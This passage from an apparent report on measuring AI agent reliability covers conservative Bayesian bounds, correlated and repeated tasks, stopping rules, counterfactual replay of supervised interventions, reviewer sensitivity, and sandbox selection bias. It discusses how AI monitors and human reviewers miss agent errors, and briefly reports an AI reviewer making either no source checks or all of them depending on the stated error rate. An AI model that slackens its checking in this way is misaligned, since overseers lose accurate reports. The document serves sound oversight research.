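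Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their earlier paper had set no fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Later writers had often cited the paper as setting one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the test set-up was correct then mattered more.

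### Using the worst prior that fits

Few people can justify a complete prior distribution for a new agent's failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement about it, such as 90% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. As Zhao and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), infinitely many priors fit a statement like this. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them gives the least favourable result.

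Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most e, and wants to claim that it is at most c, a less demanding figure. The worst prior puts all of the probability θ at e, the highest rate she believes in, and the rest just above c, where the claim is barely false. After n tasks without an event, her confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − c)ⁿ]

If an evaluator starts with 90% confidence that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then after 1,000 tasks without a failure she can be at least 96% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 such tasks, that minimum rises to 99%. If she starts with 50% confidence instead, the minimum after 1,000 tasks is only 71%.

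If she believes only the claim itself, so that e equals c, her confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 stays at 90% no matter how many clean tasks the trial includes. This is because the worst prior places the true rate either at 1 in 1,000 or just above it, and no amount of testing can distinguish the two. Any increase in her confidence would have to come from beliefs she had not stated.

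Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much more testing this caution requires. They asked how many demands, or calls on the software, must succeed before an assessor can claim a 99% probability that the next 46 will too. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), and the requirement rose to 46,861. The extra demands, nine-tenths of the longer test, make up for dropping the prior's other assumptions, which the assessor may never have meant to make.

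A single failure can also change the estimate drastically. Strigini and Povyakalo studied an assessor who asserts only some probability that the software is free of faults. As Salako and Muhammad explain, one failure rules out perfection, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad imperfect software might be. Her assertion therefore allows for a worst case in which the software almost always fails. To learn anything from a record that includes failures, she also needs a defensible belief that the software is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

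### Tasks that share a cause

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue. One user may give the agent unusually vague instructions, or one supplier may send invoices that the agent consistently misreads. Twenty tasks from that user provide less information than twenty from different users.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same user. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to tests of language models. The width of an interval is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5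 makes it about 22% wider.

Suppose 50 users give the agent 20 tasks each, and the correlation ρ between outcomes of the same user's tasks is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 tasks provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. If no incidents occur, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 1.4%, compared with 0.30% if all 1,000 tasks were independent.

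This adjustment is only approximate when a trial has no failures, because Kish's formula describes the precision of an average. If users' risks follow a Beta distribution with the same ρ, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 0.8%, the same as for 380 independent tasks with no failures. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that the same 1,000 rows of data are equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

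The company can't estimate ρ from a trial without incidents, because every user has the same outcome. It could estimate ρ from more common events, such as failures that the accountant corrected, but rare losses may cluster differently. It could also avoid needing ρ by counting users instead of tasks. If none of the 50 users had an incident in 20 tasks, the upper bound on the share of users who would have one is 5.8%, however correlated each user's tasks are. This bound still assumes that the users are independent of each other, which may not be true if they all work for the same company.

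Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests in two 2022 papers, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Salako and Muhammad note that in this line of work, even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

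Differences in difficulty between tasks don't by themselves invalidate the binomial model. If tasks arrive at random from a stable mix of easy and hard ones, the bound applies to the average rate for that mix. The bound for any one part of the mix is much weaker, because fewer tasks come from that part. If only 100 of the 1,000 payments were in a foreign currency, the upper bound for those payments is about 3%. If the agent's rate changes during the trial, the estimate is an average over the whole trial and may not describe the agent's performance at the end.

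### Repeated runs of the same task

Agents often give different results when they repeat a task, so testers run each task several times. The extra runs show how consistent the agent is but reveal little about tasks outside the test.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, demonstrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks of varying difficulty, with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks gives 0.073, almost three times as much, so the 400 runs give about as much information as 47 independent tasks. Adding more runs kept reducing the first standard error but left most of the second, which came from the small number of tasks.

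Tests of real agents show similar clustering. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. They found that the share of variation due to differences between questions, which corresponds to ρ here, ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. With these values, the design effect implies that 64 runs of one question gave only as much information as 1.3 to 3.2 independent questions.

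Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks before adding repeats. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. But their basic formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of runs as if all were independent. Milletarì and Kundu's simulation shows how misleading this can be when the estimate is meant to cover new tasks.

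In *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots controlled by AI agents, researchers had two fresh copies of an agent, one after the other, retry tasks that the agent had failed. The two retries had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 (90%) and 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5 (72%). If nearly all attempts succeed, agreement can be high without any clustering, so these percentages can't simply replace ρ. They do suggest that repeating a task often adds little new information.

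An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but the probability of ten successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 35% for the first agent and 90% for the second. Researchers call the probability of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k, and it matters for an agent that repeats the same job every day.

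Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, and the ability to predict failure. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy improved considerably but reliability improved only slightly. A higher average success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become more consistent.

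Retries also complicate the estimate, because an agent that fails may be able to continue from where it stopped. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where the event to count is the agent's success. They reanalysed an earlier test in which agents failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they support that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed after release than it was in the test.

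### When the trial stops

Stopping a trial at the first incident may be the responsible choice, but it makes the obvious estimate of the incident rate too high on average. If the incident occurs on task N, that estimate is 1/N. Its expected value is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), where p is the true rate, so a true rate of 1% gives an average estimate of about 4.7%. At that true rate, an agent that fails on its fifth task gets an estimate of 20%, while one that first fails on task 300 gets 0.33%. The average is too high because the overestimates can be much larger than the underestimates.

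If a trial stops at its first incident, on task N, the analyst can still calculate a valid upper bound by applying the zero-event formula to the N − 1 tasks before it. Alternatively, the trial can continue, if it is safe, until a planned number of incidents, k, has occurred. If k is at least two and the last of these incidents occurs on task N, the estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1) is correct on average. For example, if a trial is planned to stop at the third incident and that incident occurs on task 301, the estimate is 2/300, or 0.67%.

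Companies can also bias the result in their favour by checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the bound falls below the target. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995 event-free cases for a different kind of AI system, notes that stopping in response to the outcomes requires a sequential method, one that allows for repeated checks. A simple version is to plan five checks and use a 99% bound at each, so that the chance that any of the five bounds is too low is at most 5%. After 1,000 clean tasks, this raises the bound from about 0.30% to about 0.46%.

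Restarting the count after every failure can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company using this rule needs 2,995 tasks in a row without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually produce such a run, after about 19,000 tasks on average. If the company reports only that run, the record looks the same as that of an agent that passed on its first attempt.

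The company may argue that it fixed the fault each time, so the earlier tasks no longer count, but a repair can fail or introduce a new fault. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing. On that assumption, with all failure rates equally likely at the start, one failure raises the number of demands required in their example from 4,602 to 9,229. Whether to combine results from different model versions is a separate question.

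## What supervisors prevent and what they miss

Suppose an accountant supervises an agent as it makes 1,000 payments. She intervenes in 40 of them, and one payment causes a loss large enough to count as an incident. The exact method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.47% on the incident rate with her checks in place, but the company also wants to know the rate without her checks.

### Two outcomes for every task

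Every task has two potential outcomes, one with the supervisor and one without. The supervised rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure with the supervisor in place. The unsupervised rate is the number per unit of exposure that the same agent would cause on the same tasks with no supervisor. A trial reveals only the supervised outcome of each task, because the company can't make the same payment twice, once with the accountant and once without.

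| Incident with the accountant? | Incident without her? | Her effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | She prevented an incident |
| Yes | Yes | She failed to prevent an incident |
| Yes | No | She caused an incident |

The unsupervised incident rate equals the supervised rate, plus the rate of incidents the supervisor prevented, minus the rate of incidents the supervisor caused. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses potential outcomes in a similar way to define harm case by case. By that definition, an action that is better on average can still harm many individuals. Supervision can likewise lower the incident rate while causing a few incidents.

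The company needs the supervised rate if it plans to keep the accountant's checks and the unsupervised rate if it plans to remove them. The difference can be very large. Over 100,000 payments, a rate of 0.1% means 100 incidents and a rate of 4.1% means 4,100, and the trial described above is compatible with both rates.

### Bounds from the intervention log

If the accountant's interventions never cause harm, the one incident would also have occurred without her, so the unsupervised rate for these payments is at least 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If she affects outcomes only by intervening, the 960 payments she left alone would have ended the same way without her. At worst, all 40 payments she intervened in would have caused incidents. Adding the one that did occur gives a rate of at most 41 in 1,000, or 4.1%.

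In general, if a trial of n tasks has k incidents and m tasks with interventions, the unsupervised rate lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. Because m counts tasks, a payment that the accountant corrected three times adds only one to it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the same range for robots whose operators sometimes take over, and warns that it is not a confidence interval. The range accounts only for not knowing how these particular tasks would have ended without intervention. To allow for chance as well, the company can treat all 40 tasks with interventions as incidents and calculate the exact bound for 41 events in 1,000, which is about 5.3%.

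The accountant's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which economists call the selective labels problem. The 40 missing outcomes could be filled in from similar payments that she let through, but according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a single estimate requires two assumptions. Among cases that look alike in the data, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of going through. If the accountant blocks a payment because she remembers a phone call from the supplier, she breaks the first assumption, since the call isn't in the log. She breaks the second if she blocks every payment to a new supplier.

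### When the bounds fail

Interventions can cause harm. If the accountant blocks a valid payment, the supplier might charge a late fee large enough to count as an incident. If that was the trial's only incident, the agent alone might have caused none, so the lower bound falls to zero. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, effective oversight should also reduce the risks that people introduce by intervening. The company should therefore record whether each incident followed an intervention.

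Supervisors also influence agents in ways that an intervention log doesn't capture. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides monitoring agents and reviewing the results, the developers configured agents beforehand and planned the work with them. An accountant who tells the agent to compare every account number with the contract may prevent errors without the log recording an intervention. The true failure rate without supervision could then be above 4.1%.

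A single intervention can also affect later tasks. Suppose the accountant corrects an account number in the supplier file, and the next 20 payments to that supplier go through safely. Without her correction, those 20 might also have caused losses, which would raise the upper bound to 61 in 1,000, or 6.1%. The company can make this adjustment if it logged the change to the file. Adjusting for advice and planning is much harder, so the company should either keep providing them after release or test the agent without them.

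### Replaying blocked actions

The company can narrow the range by investigating what the blocked actions would have done. In counterfactual replay, an analyst restores a copy of the system to its state just before the intervention, runs the agent's original action and observes the result. If 10 of the 40 blocked actions would have caused incidents, the estimated unsupervised rate is (1 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 1.1%. Waymo has used simulations in a similar way after safety drivers took over its cars.

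If the company can run only 20 replays, it should choose the actions at random. Five harmful results would again give an estimate of 1.1%. But 20 actions would remain unexamined, so the rate for these payments could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.6%.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models' ability to repair failures in a simulated back office, where agents refund customers, cancel orders and adjust stock. After an agent failed a task, another model chose one step and a replacement action for it. The software reran the recorded actions up to that step, checked that every response matched the original exactly and carried out the replacement. The original agent then continued on its own five times, and another five times after repeating its original action instead. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

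The researchers selected 62 failures on tasks that the agents failed consistently, and thirteen models attempted to repair them. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points. No difference between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

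The comparison is the more useful part of this design for a supervised trial, because it estimates what happens when nobody corrects the agent. When the software restarted the failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. One replay is not enough because a failed run can succeed when repeated, so a company should replay each blocked action several times and use the proportion of replays that end in harm. An action that causes a loss in three of five replays adds 0.6 to the expected number of incidents.

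Replay can also expose harmful interventions. In one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the agent's €2.66 refund with one of €12.26. The agent then failed in all five attempts, but it succeeded in three of five after its own refund.

Replay works best when an analyst can restore everything the agent affects. The invoice company can copy its own ledger, but not its bank or its suppliers, so the analyst would have to model whether the bank would have rejected a payment and whether the supplier would have returned the money within 60 days. The estimate then depends on that model. A careless replay can also repeat real payments, a risk that Wang and colleagues note for agents restored from checkpoints. The analyst also needs the same version of the agent, which may be unavailable if the developer has updated it.

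The form of supervision affects how much work replay requires. *READY or Not* distinguishes reviewing finished work from intervening during a task. If a person only accepts or rejects the finished result, analysts can apply different review rules to the same saved runs. If the person intervenes partway through, the agent's later actions depend on the intervention, so analysts must run the agent again under each rule.

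### Why interventions are not a count of failures

Supervisors stop some sound actions and let some faulty ones through, so a company that skips replay and counts the 40 interventions as 40 failures will usually get the wrong number.

Canale and Soulis measured both kinds of mistake in a second experiment, with AI models as the supervisors. Five models watched 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Each supervisor could replace one irreversible action per run. The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and in one to eight of the successful ones.

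GPT-6 Luna intervened in all 62 failing runs and eight sound ones. Its interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 32.9 points, equivalent to preventing about 20 failures. The number of interventions, 70, was therefore close to the number of failing runs but more than three times the number of failures prevented.

The number of interventions was close to the number of failures only because most of the runs were failing. Suppose a supervisor with the same habits watched 1,000 runs, of which 50 were heading for failure. It would intervene in all 50 and in about 300 of the other 950, so interventions would outnumber failures seven to one.

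Human supervisors also differ in how much doubt they tolerate. Suppose an agent submits 30 wrong payments in 1,000. A cautious accountant stops all 80 unfamiliar payments, 27 of which are wrong. A more relaxed colleague stops only the 15 she is sure are wrong. Their intervention rates are 8.0% and 1.5%, but the agent's failure rate is 3.0% in both cases. So a fall in interventions during a trial may mean that the agent has improved or that its supervisor has relaxed.

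Asking supervisors to stop only "risky" actions doesn't solve this problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) rejects the common assumption that there is one correct standard of risk, and argues that too many approval requests can make a system less safe because reviewers tire. Standards can also vary with what a person wants. In a study described below, one participant noticed that an agent had found only five of the six recipes requested, and decided that five was probably good enough.

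### The reviewer as an imperfect test

A reviewer who checks an agent's work resembles a medical test for a disease. Sensitivity is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of sound actions that the reviewer lets through. If the true failure rate is π, the share of actions flagged is:

sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term counts the failures that the reviewer caught, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for π gives the corrected failure rate:

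π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for AI models that grade other models' work and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the accountant flags 90 of 1,000 payments, or 9%, and her specificity is 97%. If her sensitivity is 70%, the corrected failure rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.67, or 9.0%. The rate stays about the same because her roughly 27 false alarms cancel out her roughly 27 misses. If her sensitivity is 50%, the corrected rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.47, or 12.8%, which means the agent made about 128 wrong payments and she missed half of them.

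When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on specificity. If she flags 40 payments in 1,000 and her sensitivity is 70%, the corrected rate is 2.9% with a specificity of 98%, 1.5% with 97% and zero with 96%. At 96%, she would flag 40 payments even if the agent made no mistakes.

The formula gives a negative answer if the flagged share is smaller than the expected share of false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A negative answer can also result from too little data on the reviewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the error rates of AI systems that recommend products, and three of the four corrected rates for films fell below zero. The specificity estimate for films came from only three examples.

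Even with good data, the correction increases uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)². If sensitivity falls from 70% to 50% in the accountant's case, the variance roughly doubles. The corrected rate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

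A clean record provides almost no information if sensitivity is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about 20% of the error patterns in agents handling customer transactions. In an illustrative calculation, if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true failure rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flags nothing, the company can't bound the true rate without human checks.

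The correction estimates the number of failures, but the decision to remove supervision usually depends on incidents. In the payment trial, any wrong payment that the accountant missed went through, so any losses that someone noticed are already in the incident count. The company needs replay to estimate the harm that the payments she stopped would have caused. It needs her sensitivity to estimate the total number of failures, including those whose harm nobody has noticed yet.

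### Measuring what reviewers miss

One way to measure a reviewer's sensitivity is to plant errors in the agent's work and count how many she catches. The company needs to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If the accountant catches seven of ten, the 95% interval for her sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%. If she catches 70 of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, because obvious mistakes, such as an extra zero on a payment, would make her look more sensitive than she is.

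Planting errors may also change how carefully reviewers work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up source data while checking drafts written by another model. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the faulty drafts. When it could choose how many lookups to make, it made either none or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched from none to nine when the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. People may respond more gradually. But if a company plants enough errors to raise a 2% failure rate to 5%, it may end up measuring reviewers who are being more careful than usual.

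A blind second review avoids this problem because it uses the agent's real errors. Another person checks a random sample of the work without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the second reviewer checks all 90 payments that the accountant flagged and finds that 63 were wrong. She also checks 300 of the 910 that the accountant passed and finds nine more errors. That is 3%, so the accountant missed about 27 wrong payments. The accountant's sensitivity is therefore about 63 ÷ (63 + 27), or 70%. Chance alone leaves a range of about 55% to 83%, because the estimate of missed payments is based on only nine errors.

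This calculation requires a sample of the work that the first reviewer passed, as well as the flagged cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and that people review about 50. Even a careful review of those 50 can't show how many problems the monitors miss. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample in which each case has a known probability of selection. A company can then check more of the suspicious cases and correct for the oversampling.

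The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because it may influence her. In the study of AI recommendation systems, the labelling form showed people the automated judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledged could draw them towards it. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which two staff members at a research centre rated 507 findings by an agent about ten scholars without seeing each other's ratings. They could also add findings that the agent had missed.

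Both reviewers may still overlook the same subtle errors, which would make their estimated sensitivity too high. Simple agreement is even less informative, because when failures are rare, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with the agent almost all the time. Agreement figures, such as those from physicians in the Utah prescription pilot, should therefore be read alongside separate evidence on how many errors the reviewers could detect.

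A company also can't measure sensitivity once and rely on that figure indefinitely. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so rates measured on one agent don't generally apply to another. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), correcting results with error rates measured on an earlier version of an agent can make a close comparison between versions less accurate. Both papers are about AI judges, but human reviewers have the same problem if a new version makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones.

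### How well people review agents' work

Recent experiments suggest people miss many of the errors in agents' work. The samples are small and the tasks artificial, so the figures are better treated as a warning than as values for the formula.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automated checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

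Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They recognised four others but failed to fix them, and counting those would raise sensitivity to 45%. For 34 of the 43 defects left unfixed, participants had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the required checks, so an activity log would have made them look diligent. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

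Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Such differences greatly affect the corrected failure rate. If 9% of actions are flagged and specificity is 97%, a sensitivity of 75% gives a failure rate of 8.3%, while 39% gives 16.7%. A sensitivity of 8% gives an impossible 120%, because a reviewer that poor would never flag 9% of actions.

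In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three types of summary. In the third, they used either the agent's existing interface or a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

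| What participants used | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text summary with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |
| Existing interface (third study) | 54% | 92% |
| New interface (third study) | 54% | 100% |

The first three rows do not compare the summaries fairly, because each was used with different tasks. In the third study, which balanced the tasks, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface. The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the other.

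Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review other reasons for missed errors, including the volume of material that agents produce, people's tendency to accept automated suggestions and fatigue from repeated requests for approval. These causes tend to make misses cluster. If the accountant trusts every payment that matches an invoice, she may miss all the payments based on forged invoices, whatever share of errors she catches on average.

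Real supervisors may do better than these participants because they know their own work and have more to lose. One participant in the Python study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the stakes were high. But participants in both experiments had only a few tasks to check, whereas an accountant may face hundreds of payments a week.

### How much review an agent needs

A company doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. It can let the agent handle the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to a person. The success rate of the whole system is then:

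(share handled alone × success rate on those) + (share reviewed × success rate after review)

*READY or Not* applies this formula to 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To meet a target of 76% with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong.

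These results assume a 90% success rate for reviewed cases. By the researchers' figures, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers resolved only about 68% of those cases correctly, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. These percentages include cases that the agent had already answered correctly and the reviewer only had to leave alone, so they are not sensitivities. Still, an agent that relies more on review is more exposed to reviewers' mistakes, and a company can't tell whether it meets the target until it has measured how well its reviewers perform.

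## How firms, users and tasks enter a trial

Even if the company fully corrects for the accountant's influence and knows how often its agent would have failed on the trial's payments, it doesn't know how often the agent will fail on next year's, because the trial may have used easier payments. Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in the trial differ in risk from those in the target population, meaning the users, tasks and conditions the estimate is supposed to cover.

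A series of choices determines which cases a trial records. A firm applies, an authority admits it, and the firm picks a product. The firm then finds sites and users and decides which tasks the agent may attempt, and the agent may pass some to a person. Small biases at each stage multiply. If four of these choices each lower the failure rate by a fifth, the rate in the trial is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the rate in the target population.

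A company measuring its own agent's failure rate can ignore which other firms applied, but a regulator that wants to know how often payment agents fail across an industry has to consider every stage of selection.

### Firms that apply and firms that get in

The FCA received 52 applications for the first group in AI Live Testing, according to a freedom-of-information reply from the FCA (2025), and the group had seven members. Seventeen applications came from firms that automate compliance and 14 from firms that advise on or distribute investments. Only one was labelled retail and corporate banking, yet the group included NatWest and Santander. Applicants chose their own sector labels and the FCA didn't check them, so we can't tell from these figures which kinds of firm were most likely to be admitted.

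Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, took part in both the first group and the second group of eight, so 14 firms filled the 15 places listed by the FCA. The selection panel tries to make the groups broadly representative of financial markets, with both smaller and larger firms, and about half of the places went to large institutions. But 14 firms are too few to support precise claims about an industry. Even if the FCA had drawn them at random and none had an incident, the 95% upper bound on the share of firms that would have an incident would be 19%.

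Applicants had to show that they were ready, so the selection of firms was far from random. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* (2026) require a firm to have built a working proof of concept, identified its AI-specific risks, done some testing and made plans to deploy within months. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, describes the scheme as a way out of "perpetual pilots" for firms close to release. The FCA sends firms at an earlier stage to a separate service, the Supercharged Sandbox. Firms that meet the entry requirements probably have lower failure rates than the industry as a whole. Voluntary application also biases the sample towards lower failure rates, since a firm that expects embarrassing results can choose not to apply.

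Selection can continue after firms enter a trial. The FCA may end a firm's participation if its use of AI is immature or makes too little progress. Suppose seven systems enter a trial, five with a failure rate of 1% and two with a rate of 5%, for an average of 2.1%. If the two with the higher rate leave and the final report covers only the systems that finished, the average falls to 1%.

Some admission criteria could instead raise the failure rate. The panel considers how innovative each proposal is compared with current practice, and nobody has much experience with the likely faults of a new kind of system. The FCA also asks applicants about their difficulties with its rules. A firm with a routine product and no such difficulties has little reason to apply, so applicants may have harder problems than other firms.

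### Eligibility in the EU and the choice of authority

The EU AI Act's *Article 58* requires sandboxes to admit any provider that meets transparent and fair selection criteria, and makes access free for small and medium-sized firms. The European Commission has to set common principles for those criteria. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission's draft rules would limit eligibility to systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modifications. This would exclude agents already on the market that work well and are not being significantly changed.

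The systems in an EU sandbox may therefore be less mature, and fail more often, than systems already in use. The appliedAI Institute recommends prioritizing highly novel systems, which would strengthen this effect. If the FCA's trials eventually show a lower failure rate than the EU's, the difference in admission rules could be enough to explain it.

Firms may also be able to choose which national authority supervises them. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, warns that these authorities may have unequal resources and that providers might pick the less stringent sandboxes. Article 58 gives them more reason to do so, because the Commission's rules must give participation the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a firm would get the same recognition from a lenient sandbox as from a strict one.

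The effect of this choice on the failure rate is hard to predict. A lenient authority may admit weaker systems and allow riskier tasks, which would raise the true rate. It may also require fewer records, which would lower the recorded rate. At first, firms had little choice of authority. Spain's sandbox, which began with 12 high-risk systems, was the only one running in August 2025, according to a count that Marcelin cites. The member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general on 4 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation and do not bind national authorities.

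### Products, sites and users

A firm with several agents will probably enter one that it expects to do well, especially if a regulator is watching. It may instead enter its most troublesome one to get help with it. Either way, the result applies to one product in one setting. Towers argues that people can understand an AI system's risks only in its specific use, including the controls and human checks around the model. By that reasoning, a bank's good results with a debt-advice agent are weak evidence that the same model will handle complaints well for an insurer.

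The choice of site has similar effects. If the invoice company starts with the office that keeps the tidiest supplier records, the agent will make fewer mistakes than it would elsewhere. If the company starts with the office with the worst backlog, because that office needs the most help, the agent may do worse than elsewhere.

Users who volunteer for a trial tend to be interested in AI and good at using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples among the threats to generalising from a study, and warns that findings from experiments with AI-literate participants may not hold for less experienced users.

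Some experiments measure how access to AI changes people's performance, and trials of agents recruit people in much the same way. Experienced users write clearer instructions, which should lower the failure rate, but they may also attempt harder tasks. A programmer who knows a coding agent well might ask it to restructure a whole application, while a beginner asks for a small fix. The agent could then fail more often on the expert's tasks.

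Users can also leave, which can make the agent seem to improve. Suppose 100 users each give an agent ten tasks a week. The agent fails on 1% of tasks for 80 of them and on 5% for the other 20, whose work is harder. The overall failure rate in the first week is 1.8%. If ten of those 20 users give up, the weekly rate falls to 1.4%, although the agent hasn't changed. The company can check for this by tracking the failure rate among users who stayed throughout.

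### Permitted tasks and cases the agent hands over

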